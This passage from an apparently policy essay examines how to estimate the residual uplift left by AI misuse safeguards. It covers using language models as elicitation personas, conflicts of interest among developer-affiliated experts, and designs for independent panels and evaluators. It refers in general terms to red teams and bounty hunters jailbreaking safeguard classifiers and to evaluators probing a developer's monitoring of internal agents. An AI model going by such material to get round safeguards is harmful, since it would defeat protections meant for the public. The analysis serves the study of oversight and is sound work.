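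The errors in quantities would matter most in the running example. If a model's estimate were 300 attempts instead of 1,000, the residual uplift would fall from 15 to 4.5 and the company would release its model. Even the close match on probabilities may not be close enough. If the 10% success rate is estimated 6% too high and the 4% rate 6% too low, they become 10.6% and 3.76%, and the uplift between them grows by 14%. If "6%" means percentage points, an error of that size in one rate could eliminate the uplift.

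Lorenz and Fritz tested a more complete version of the method, though their study isn't fully independent of the SaferAI study, which Fritz co-authored. Five personas receive the evidence and separately give estimates with reasons. Another instance of the model acts as mediator, summarising the answers and the main arguments without saying who made them. The personas then revise their estimates, and the analyst takes their mean or median.

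Since nobody knows the true values of most risk parameters, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on a question with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the personas predict it, in a single round, from the scores of other systems. They repeated this for every score on three benchmarks. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other scores as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the models lost most of their skill, which suggests they had been using relevant knowledge rather than only finding patterns in the numbers. But the personas' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

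This is good evidence that the models can predict how AI systems will score on tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models can estimate how many people will attempt an attack or how soon those people will give up. For questions more like these, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the models with human panels.

### Agreement with humans is not accuracy

In the malware pilot described earlier, the two human groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz found that GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the group with the higher estimates. If the other group was right, the model was wrong by a wide margin. In the laboratory trial, where the true rate is known, a model that matched the median virologist would have put the success rate without AI more than four times too high. A model could easily repeat specialists' errors in this way, because models learn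 partly from what specialists write.

Different models also err in different directions. On the ransomware questions about quantities in SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave estimates well below those of the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of uplift than the humans did when the hypothetical AI system was very capable. Their prompts differed from SaferAI's, so the choice of model may not fully explain the different results. Still, a company can't correct the models' estimates by raising every quantity by a fixed amount. The closed models in both studies date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but someone would have to test them on similar questions to find out.

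Five personas also don't provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study's first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the choice of model. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, rather than from the final spread.

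Lorenz and Fritz also found a mistake that most of the personas shared. According to the background material, 30% of ransomware victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment. On each model, four of the five personas started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The ability to repeat an elicitation like this is an advantage, and a company could use it to find ambiguous questions before a human panel sees them. But in this case the human answers revealed that something was wrong, and without them, four matching answers out of five could have been taken for agreement.

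### When the model comes from the company under review

SaferAI chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an estimator and also used that model's score on one benchmark to define the current state of the art. The model was therefore partly estimating how much damage criminals could do with a system about as capable as itself. This is odd, but not much of a conflict of interest, because SaferAI wasn't judging Anthropic's safeguards.

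The conflict of interest would be more serious if a developer used its own model to estimate the access share for its own classifier. The developer trains the model, writes the prompt and can run the model as often as it likes. If it tried ten wordings and got residual uplifts between 8 and 20, it could report the 8 without inventing anything. Training might also have led the model to describe the company's safeguards favourably. The comparisons between Claude and GPT don't show whether this happens, because the questions were about hypothetical AI systems rather than either company's products.

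A company that still wants model estimates should fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance, have an outsider do the runs, and use models from several developers. At least one model should have openly available weights, so that the outsider can run it without involving the developer or sending confidential logs to a competitor. In the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the closed ones, though a third, Llama 4 Maverick, did noticeably worse on one benchmark. The company should report the models' answers separately from the human ones. If only two qualified people were willing to estimate a number, it should report two experts for that number, however many personas agree with them.

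## How a stake in the answer can change an expert's estimate

A developer has a conflict of interest when it uses its own model or staff to judge its own classifier. A developer-affiliated expert is someone with a job, shares, contract income or another material tie to the company whose safeguard the panel is judging. Such a tie can produce a favourable estimate in at least four ways, only one of which is dishonest.

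### Four routes to a favourable number

An engineer's evidence, weighed neutrally, might support an access share of 0.25. In the running example, that leaves a residual uplift of 15 extra successful attacks a year, which is above the company's threshold of 10. If the engineer tells the panel 0.15 instead, the estimated uplift falls to 9, which is below the threshold.

The engineer may believe 0.25 and say 0.15 because they want the launch to go ahead. This is deliberate shading.

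Or the engineer may sincerely believe 0.15 because of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often unknowingly, in favour of the conclusion one wants. When the red team gets past the classifier, the engineer thinks of reasons why a real attacker wouldn't, but accepts the result without scrutiny when the red team fails. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

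A third possibility is selective exposure, where the engineer reasons fairly but from a skewed sample. Company logs already show more of a classifier's successes than its failures, and a team working towards a launch date may add to the skew by sharing good results and leaving bad ones in a ticket queue.

The last route, selection, operates before the engineer has seen any evidence. People who think classifiers are hopeless probably don't apply for jobs building them, and those who lose confidence in them may leave. The remaining staff could then be more optimistic than equally well-informed people elsewhere, even if none of them has changed their mind.

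Which of these is at work affects how much removing the stake would help. If the engineer resigned and sold their shares, deliberate shading should stop. Motivated reasoning might fade more slowly, since the engineer has spent a year defending the classifier to colleagues. Selective exposure would last until they saw different evidence, and any optimism they brought to the job might never go away.

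### Which answers favour release

For some numbers it is obvious which answer would help a company that wants to release its model. For others it isn't:

| Number | Answer that favours release |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Fewer |
| Time attackers are willing to invest | Less |
| Damage per success | Less |
| Success without AI | Higher |
| Success with an unguarded model | Lower |
| Requests a novice would make per day | More |
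| Evasion time | Longer |
| Access share | Lower |
| Delay from a ban | Longer |
| Patching speed | Faster |
| Weakening after release | Slower |

A high estimate of success without AI favours release, because uplift is the difference between success with AI and success without it. An expert who says that terrorists can manage well with textbooks therefore makes the AI system look less dangerous, though the answer may sound alarmist. A high estimate of requests per day makes the safeguard look stronger. In the earlier example, a novice made five requests a day and had a 10% chance of success after 100 of them, and evasion added 30 days. If the same 20 days of work took ten requests a day, the attacker would need 200 answers and evasion would add about 60 days.

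Small changes in several numbers add up quickly. If a panel moves all four numbers in the running example by a tenth in the direction that favours release, the residual uplift becomes

$$900 \times 0.225 \times (0.09 - 0.044) \approx 9.3,$$

which is below the threshold. Moving them a tenth the other way gives about 22. No reviewer would be likely to object to 900 attempts instead of 1,000, or to 4.4% instead of 4%. If only half the panel leaned this way and the rest were neutral, the averages would move by a twentieth and the result would be about 12, so the company would still have to hold the model back.

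### Experiments in which researchers chose the client

The most direct evidence that a stake changes professional judgement comes from courts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four files on sexual offenders, misleading some into believing that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts had received two days of training in return for agreeing to do paid work for a state agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Some weeks later they met a real lawyer and scored the offenders with two standard risk assessment tools.

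Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, though not every expert showed the effect. The largest gap between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The same association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. If the same holds for safeguards, a stake should distort estimates of attackers' patience more than it distorts red-team timings.

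The experts were also poor judges of who was at risk of bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, public-sector experts expected private practitioners to be the vulnerable ones, older experts pointed to younger ones, and newcomers pointed to experienced ones. A company therefore learns little by asking its engineers whether they can be objective.

Auditors are a closer match for company staff, because their job is to decide whether someone else's figures are acceptable. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them. The other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved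 the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors' own estimates of the right figures differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither age nor years of experience made a difference.

A gap of eight percentage points is modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. But the client was fictional, and nobody's income depended on pleasing it. The auditors also had reasons to watch for bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A safeguard engineer has a real employer and probably gets no such warning, so the effect on an engineer could well be larger. It could also be smaller, if engineers are used to having tests prove them wrong.

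Moore and colleagues then tried to separate lying from sincere bias. They had members of the public act as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Each agent gave a valuation that both the buyer and seller saw, then gave the researchers a private one that was meant to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors. If the agents had only been deliberately slanting their public valuations, their private ones should have been neutral. The private valuations were still biased, and Moore and colleagues conclude that people believed their own slanted valuations. The $3 reward was a small incentive to think harder, but the agents had held their roles for only one session, whereas an engineer may have held theirs for years.

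Assigning people to a side doesn't always change their final answer. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's statement was credible. They randomly told each participant that they were working for the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, though the study had a good chance of detecting only a medium-sized or larger effect and could have missed a small one. However, participants working for the defence put more weight on points that undermined the statement than those working for the alleged victim's side did. A structured method of comparing explanations did not significantly reduce this slant.

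That result matters when specialists brief a panel. An engineer could give a reasonable access share when asked for one, but spend most of the briefing on the attacks that failed. The panel's estimates would then lean toward the answer the engineer has a stake in, even though the panel never saw the engineer's own number.

### Comparisons between people who chose their employers

Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes an early study of opposing experts who scored the same offenders for psychopathic traits. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and the differences consistently favoured the side that had hired them. Being hired may have changed their scores, but experts and lawyers choose each other in real trials, so the lawyers may also have looked for experts who already tended to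 favour their side.

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, found that the experts do some of the sorting themselves. She measured 206 forensic psychologists' support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whose death-penalty cases they would take:

| Would accept work from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
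|---|---|---|
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Anyone | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |

Nobody would work only for the prosecution, so the experts sorted themselves in one direction. Strong opponents of the death penalty tended either to choose the defence or to stay out altogether. Something similar could happen when an AI company invites outsiders to judge its safeguard. If the people who most distrust AI companies decline, those who accept will on average be more favourable, even if none of them has ever taken the company's money. The experiment by Murrie and Boccaccini shows that being hired also has a separate effect, so the two may well add up.

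Toxicology is a closer parallel to the work of a safeguard panel. Toxicologists have to judge how far a test on animals applies to people, much as the panel has to judge how far a red-team test applies to real attackers. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked American toxicologists whether they agreed that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. In industry, 22% agreed, compared with 48.9% in academia and 52.7% in government.

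The industry toxicologists didn't distrust animal tests in general. In a shorter article also called *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic say that they were somewhat more confident than other experts that such tests predict effects on human health. Their confidence fell below that of the others once a test had found evidence of cancer. Two later surveys put both questions to toxicologists, one in Canada (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and one in Britain (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*):

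| Employer | Agree that animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | Agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: industry | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Canada: academia | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Canada: government | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Britain: industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Britain: academia | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Britain: government | 50.0% | 35.2% |

Someone can reasonably agree with the first statement but not the second, since animal studies often use very high doses. But in both countries, agreement fell most among people in industry. The equivalent at an AI company would be an employee who trusts red teaming when the safeguard holds but considers it unrealistic when the safeguard fails.

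These surveys can't show that working in industry caused the difference. Women made up 38.1% of the British academics but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists, and women generally rated chemical risks higher than men did. People in industry also did more product testing and less research. The later gaps are uncertain too, because each Canadian group had only 37 to 60 people, and a gap the size of the British one between industry and academia could easily arise by chance in a survey that small. Still, all three surveys found a difference in the same direction, which is some reason to take the pattern seriously. Slovic and colleagues say that working out the causes would take research designed for that purpose.

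Estimates of nuclear power costs also differed by employer, but few people would guess that industry experts gave the highest ones. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building reactors in 2030. After allowing for differences in technology, funding and study design, they found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did.

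If industry experts had been trying to sell reactors, they should have given the lowest figures. They may have known more about how building projects overrun, or academics may spend more of their time on designs that nobody has built yet. Some people in industry may also have thought high costs would help the case for public research money, in which case the figures would reflect a stake. We can't tell from the elicitations which of these explanations is right. American experts also expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did, so large gaps can appear between groups with no obvious difference in what they stand to gain.

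### Nobody has run the comparison for AI safeguards

There appears to be no published study in which researchers assigned experts to work for an AI developer or for someone else, gave them the same evidence about a safeguard, and compared their estimates. Even simple comparisons of experts' estimates by employer are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk surveys grouped people by expertise, not by employer, and only about six people from industry answered Uuk and colleagues' survey on safety measures.

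The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give every participant the same red-team results and ban records, tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and ask everyone to estimate the access share. Finding enough people would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the largest one among the forensic experts, researchers would need about 22 people per group. For an effect as small as the auditors', they would need about 115 per group, and there may not be 230 experienced red teamers willing to take part.

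Another approach would be to check how often outside testers have confirmed companies' claims about their safeguards. That record is hard to interpret, because companies have some control over what enters it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when outsiders test a system using non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. The contracts for these tests are rarely public. Suppose that outsiders run ten tests and confirm the company's claim in six. If the company blocks publication of three of the four bad results, the public record will show six confirmations out of seven.

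*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles: developers have reportedly limited what evaluators can see of a model and demanded very fast results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but there are already tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

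The case for expecting bias in safeguard estimates rests on analogy. It seems strong enough to justify precautions, since the effect has appeared among trained professionals who had ethical duties to be impartial. But it doesn't justify a correction, such as adding 0.05 to every employee's estimate of the access share, because nobody knows the size of the effect, and some employees may be biased in the opposite direction.

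### Why an insider may give the worse figure

An engineer may know about weaknesses that no outsider has found. For example, the published red-team results might support an access share of 0.25, but the engineer might estimate 0.4 after seeing two jailbreaks in the logs that the company hasn't managed to patch. The residual uplift would then be 24 instead of 15. If the organisers dismissed the engineer as biased without hearing the reasons, they would miss the most worrying evidence available.

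Employees of the same company also have different stakes in the estimate. A release manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to prefer a low estimate of residual uplift. The engineer who runs the classifier may get the blame if it fails in public, which is a reason to be cautious. But that engineer may also have built the classifier and want it to look good.

An engineer who wants more money for the safeguard team has to show that the safeguard prevents a lot of harm. Both the harm prevented and the harm that remains grow with the number of attempts, so the release manager would like the panel to estimate 500 attempts, while the engineer might prefer 2,000. Both would welcome a low estimate of the access share, unless the engineer is asking for money to fix the classifier before launch.

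Shares in the company give every employee some interest in a successful release, but also an interest in avoiding a disaster that would destroy the company's value. The first interest probably matters more to someone who can sell their shares soon after the launch.

These are guesses about incentives, and none of the studies above tested them on safeguard staff. But they suggest that "works for the developer" is too crude a category. A panel's organisers need to know what each expert would gain or lose from the particular number they are estimating.

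### Stakes outside the company

A testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client. Kalkar and colleagues say that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has volunteered for one or has commissioned and paid for it, and that payment can create a conflict of interest. The pressure can also work against the developer, because a red-teaming firm wants to look skilled and a report that finds no problems does little to show its skill. The firm may do best by finding enough problems to justify a second contract but not enough to stop the launch.

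People who propose more outside testing may have a stake in it too. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if audits became normal. Their arguments may still be right, just as an engineer's low estimate of the access share may be right.

Participants in a bounty programme earn money when they defeat a safeguard. This gives them a good reason to try hard, as the company wants, but also a reason to count a vague or incomplete answer as a success. Their experience may also mislead them if they later join a panel. Suppose 20 people attack a classifier, five succeed, and ten of the 15 who failed leave the programme. Half of the ten who remain have beaten the classifier, although only a quarter of those who tried did so. A panel recruited from those ten could easily put the access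 share too high.

Safety groups and biosecurity advocates often have no financial tie to the developer, but many have taken public positions, and an organisation's funding may depend on the danger remaining serious. A researcher who has spent years warning that safeguards are weak would find it awkward to report an access share of 0.05. The researcher may give a higher estimate without being dishonest because, as Moore and colleagues point out, people who notice a mismatch between what they have said and what they believe often change the belief. An academic who has written that fears about AI are exaggerated faces the same pressure in the opposite direction.

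Former employees may know a great deal, but they may still own shares or have left after a quarrel. Someone at a competing developer could gain if a rival's launch were delayed. But if their own company uses a similar classifier, they may prefer a lenient standard for everyone.

The effects of opposing stakes don't necessarily cancel out when estimates are averaged, because the average would depend on how many people from each side the organisers happened to invite.

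### What a disagreement leaves open

Suppose a company's engineers estimate the access share at 0.1 and outside red teamers estimate it at 0.4. The release could go ahead under the engineers' estimate but not under the red teamers'. The engineers' jobs may have influenced their estimate, but the same gap would appear if the red teamers had exaggerated, or if both groups had leaned in opposite directions from a true value of 0.25. It would also appear if everyone was unbiased and the engineers knew about a patch that went live after the red team had finished.

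Murrie and Boccaccini showed experimentally that being hired by one side changed experts' scores, but we can't tell from the gap between the prosecution's experts and the defence's which scores were closer to the truth. Perhaps only one side's scores moved. The same problem applies to the auditors, because someone working for a nervous investor might be too strict.

To find out which side is wrong, researchers need something to compare both with. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, had two independent raters rescore the files of 44 offenders to whom opposing experts had given different scores. A company could similarly have an outsider check the parts of an estimate that rest on records, by recounting how many banned users returned or repeating a red-team test on the current version of the classifier. There are no such records for the number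 of attempts or the patience of attackers, so the company may never learn which group of experts was closer on those.

It can at least find out how much of the gap comes from different information. If the red teamers see the new patch and lower their estimate from 0.4 to 0.2, most of the original disagreement had nothing to do with anyone's stake. If both sides see the same evidence and still say 0.1 and 0.4, a stake becomes a more plausible explanation, though they may just disagree about how persistent attackers are.

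## Rules and panel designs that limit conflicts of interest

When engineers and outsiders disagree about a safeguard, the company may never learn who was right. It therefore has to decide beforehand how much say to give people with a stake in the answer. The options run from weakest to strongest:

| Rule | What it prevents | Knowledge it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: experts state their ties | Hidden ties | None | Everyone knows about the tie, but the estimate still counts in full |
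| Recusal: an expert skips certain numbers | Direct influence on those numbers | The estimates of people who know the safeguard best | The expert affects the result through other numbers |
| Facts without a vote: an expert briefs the panel but gives no estimate | Affiliated estimates entering the average | The expert's overall judgement | The expert presents one-sided facts |
| Parallel panels: insiders and outsiders estimate separately | Insiders swaying outsiders | Much of the discussion between them | The company quotes whichever result it likes |
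| Full exclusion: nobody with a tie takes part | Any influence from affiliated people | Whatever the company's records don't show | Too few qualified people remain |

### Disclosure

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, however much they otherwise differ. Disclosure costs little and doesn't require anyone to leave the panel. For a safeguard panel, a useful statement would cover any shares the expert holds and when they can sell them, any bonus that depends on the launch date, any hopes of future work, and any public positions they have taken on the question.

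But disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount a biased adviser's advice enough, even when they know about the conflict of interest. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also give more biased advice, because they may feel morally free to push their own interest and may exaggerate if they expect listeners to discount what they say. The same researchers studied these two mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

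The engineer from the earlier example has evidence that supports an access share of 0.25 but says 0.15. After disclosing their shareholding to the panel, the engineer says 0.10, expecting the others to correct for it. If the panel adds 0.05, the estimate returns to 0.15 and the estimated residual uplift is 9 extra successful attacks a year instead of the 15 that the evidence supports, so the disclosure has achieved nothing. If the panel adds less, the disclosure has made the estimate worse.

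In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can soften these effects. They doubt that the more encouraging results carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain also worked on the original experiments, so this assessment isn't independent. Still, the objection applies well to safeguard panels, where an engineer may sincerely believe a figure that is too low.

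Disclosure also doesn't change the result of a panel that averages its answers unless someone acts on it, because a simple mean gives a shareholder's estimate the same weight as anyone else's. Organisers need the information to apply the stronger rules, but disclosure alone provides little protection.

### Stepping aside for particular numbers

A panel loses little if engineers don't estimate the number of attempts or the damage from an attack, since they have no special knowledge of either. It loses more without their estimates of patching speed or the delay from a ban, which they may know better than anyone. A reasonable compromise is to let them estimate a number only if an outsider could later check it against records. They could then estimate the delay from a ban but not the access share, which depends on how patient real attackers are.

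The engineer should also leave the room while the panel discusses the access share. Under the IDEA protocol, experts revise their answers after the discussion, so an engineer who isn't allowed to answer could still influence the other experts' answers by taking part.

An expert who is recused from estimating one number can still influence the result through the others. Suppose two affiliated experts on a panel of six take no part in estimating the access share, and the other four put it at 0.25. The two then estimate that there will be 500 attempts instead of 1,000, and that 5.5% would succeed without AI instead of 4%. If the other four keep the original figures, the averages become 833 attempts and 4.5%, and the residual uplift falls from 15 to about 11.5. The company should therefore check whether a higher or lower estimate favours release for every number an affiliated expert estimates,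 including those that have little to do with the safeguard.

Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule for organisations that verify AI systems. Anyone who directly holds equity in the company under review, or has an immediate family member who does, could not take part in the evaluation. This rule is easier to apply than deciding separately for each number. But on a safeguard panel, it would stop a shareholder from answering even questions whose answers outsiders can check.

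### Supplying facts without a vote

Studies of earthquake risk at nuclear sites offer a way to use people's knowledge without counting their estimates. In the 1980s, two major studies of sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. In the mid-1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a study of how to use experts better, and the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) developed what is now called the SSHAC process. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018, describe the current version of the process.

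The process separates three roles that an ordinary panel mixes together:

- Resource experts supply data.
- Proponent experts defend a particular interpretation of the data.
- Evaluators weigh all the data and interpretations.

The evaluators aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, their result should show the best-supported view, how far other reasonable views spread around it, and the more extreme views that are still defensible.

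A safeguard engineer could be a resource expert, a proponent or both, but not an evaluator. The sequence of workshops in the guidelines suggests how this might work:

1. At a workshop on the available data, the engineer presents the company's records of bans, returning users and jailbreaks, including any jailbreaks it hasn't patched. The red team presents its results. The evaluators then make their first private estimates.
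2. At a workshop on competing interpretations, the engineer may argue that the access share is 0.05, while a red teamer argues for 0.4. The evaluators question both and estimate again.
3. At a feedback workshop, the evaluators see what their estimates imply for the final result and can correct mistakes.

The use of private estimates in the first two steps comes from the IDEA protocol. In the feedback workshop, evaluators who learn that the residual uplift is just above the company's threshold may feel pressure to lower an estimate, so they should have to give a reason for any change at that stage.

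An engineer who takes both roles has to keep them apart. For example, "We banned 200 accounts and recognised 30 of the users when they returned" is data, while "So most attackers give up after a ban" is an interpretation that may be wrong, because the company may not have recognised other users who returned. The facilitator should stop the engineer from presenting the interpretation as part of the data.

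The main weakness is that the engineer can still choose which facts to present. Evaluators can ask for missing records only if they know or suspect that those records exist. Someone with access to the company's systems but no job there could help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators could work. In the first trial, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

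An embedded evaluator could check whether the engineer's jailbreak records are complete and draw a separate sample of banned accounts. However, Charnock and colleagues want every assessment to cover three areas that are central to managing risks from a company's internal use of AI. They want assessments to go further eventually, but for now an evaluator would check safeguards against outside attackers only if the developer asked.

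Researchers have used the SSHAC process in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* adapts it to other technical questions, after three pilot projects that estimated inputs for risk models, which is much the same job as a safeguard panel's. This record shows that the process is practical, but it is much weaker evidence that separating the roles makes estimates more accurate, because earthquakes strong enough to test the estimates are rare.

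### Separate panels inside and outside the company

If the company wants to know what its own staff would estimate, it can put them on a separate panel. Both panels should receive the same questions, test results and records, and make their first estimates without contact with each other. A facilitator can then give each panel the other's evidence, but not its estimates, before both answer again.

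Separate panels for insiders and outsiders stop an engineer who knows the system well from dominating the discussion. They also reveal disagreements between the groups that a single average would hide. However, the two groups can't question each other directly, so a misunderstanding that a short conversation would clear up may affect the final estimates. The company also needs enough people for two panels.

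The comparison is of little use if the outsiders don't get the company's records, because a gap between the panels would then mostly show that one group had seen more evidence. If the company can decide later which panel to quote, it will probably be tempted to quote the one that allows the release.

### Excluding everyone with a tie

A complete ban protects most clearly against influence from the company's staff and shareholders, but it may leave too few experts. Brundage and colleagues want individual auditors to have no direct financial stake in the AI company they assess, but acknowledge that many experts on the most advanced AI systems hold equity in the companies that develop them. Excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. Former employees can't always solve the problem by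 selling their shares, because many of these companies are private and their shares are hard to sell quickly.

This shortage could make a panel hard to fill. At the acceptance rate in the earlier recruitment example, a company needed to invite about 32 red teamers to have a 90% chance of getting four. If half of all qualified red teamers held shares in the company, the organisers would have to find about 64 to have 32 they could invite.

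As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company and should disclose indirect interests, such as shares held through an index fund. Other team members may hold equity if they disclose it. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many recent employees, those employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors should sign their findings, partly because a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

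This compromise doesn't transfer directly to a panel. A lead auditor can reject a subcontractor's conclusion, but nobody can overrule an expert whose estimate goes into a simple average. The closest equivalent to a subcontractor is an expert who supplies facts but gives no estimate. The analyst and the facilitator are closest to the lead auditor, because they write the questions, run the discussion and combine the answers. They should hold no equity in the company, even if some panel members do.

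Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can also distort the range of opinion. Under the NRC's 2024 guidance, an elicitation should represent the views of the technical community. If most people who have operated a large classifier work for AI developers, a panel with no developer employees will miss part of that community. Engineers from other developers could fill some of the gap, although they have stakes of their own.

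### Paying the red team

The evidence on the access share comes largely from red teamers, so their incentives matter too. Clymer and colleagues describe two groups, contractors and members of the public in a bounty programme. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising their risk score, which depends on how many harmful requests they get answered and how quickly. Members of the public earn money only for requests they get answered. The flat wage probably helps keep contractors working on a strong safeguard when successes are rare. The developer also removes contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated.

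Red teamers shouldn't hold equity in the developer or stand to gain substantially from the release. Suppose a contractor owns $200,000 of shares and expects them to rise by 5% if the model launches. The contractor would gain $10,000 from a launch, so a $5,000 bonus for breaking the safeguard may not be enough to make them try hard.

Panel members should receive a fixed fee whatever they estimate. A bonus can work for red teamers because they have to produce an actual answer from the model, which the developer can compare with what the unguarded model would have said. An expert paid the same way could earn the bonus just by giving a high risk estimate. A bonus for accuracy could work for questions that can soon be checked against records, such as how many banned users the company will recognise next month.

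### Who chooses and pays the experts

A company that chooses its own panel could look for a lenient one. Suppose any panel is equally likely to estimate the residual uplift at 8, 15 or 24. A single panel then has a one-in-three chance of giving an estimate below the threshold of 10. If the company convenes three panels and reports only the lowest estimate, the chance that the reported estimate is below the threshold rises to $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%, even if every expert is honest.

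Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that one body decide which organisations are qualified to verify AI systems. A separately governed fund administrator would collect mandatory fees from AI companies, then choose and pay the verifier. Neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern the fund. Part of the money would pay for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. Verifiers also couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

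Such an administrator could also appoint a panel's organisers. Without one, a company could pay a university a fixed sum in advance to choose and run the panel. The company would still choose the university, but it would have less influence over individual experts.

Brundage and colleagues agree that payment shouldn't depend on the result, but warn that an auditor may still soften its findings in the hope of future work. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm needs at least ten clients to keep each one at or below 10%, which is difficult when there are so few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and industry levies as other possible sources of money, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well any of them work.

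Independence also depends on who controls the final report. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affect the conclusions. The same rule would suit an elicitation. The developer might need to remove a description of a working jailbreak, but it would have no good reason to remove an estimated access share of 0.4.

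Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job at the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. The waiting period reduces the temptation to please a future employer but makes evaluators harder to recruit. It would probably be excessive for an expert who spends two days on a panel, but it makes more sense for the analyst and the facilitator, who have more influence and may work with the same company repeatedly.

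### What the new rules require

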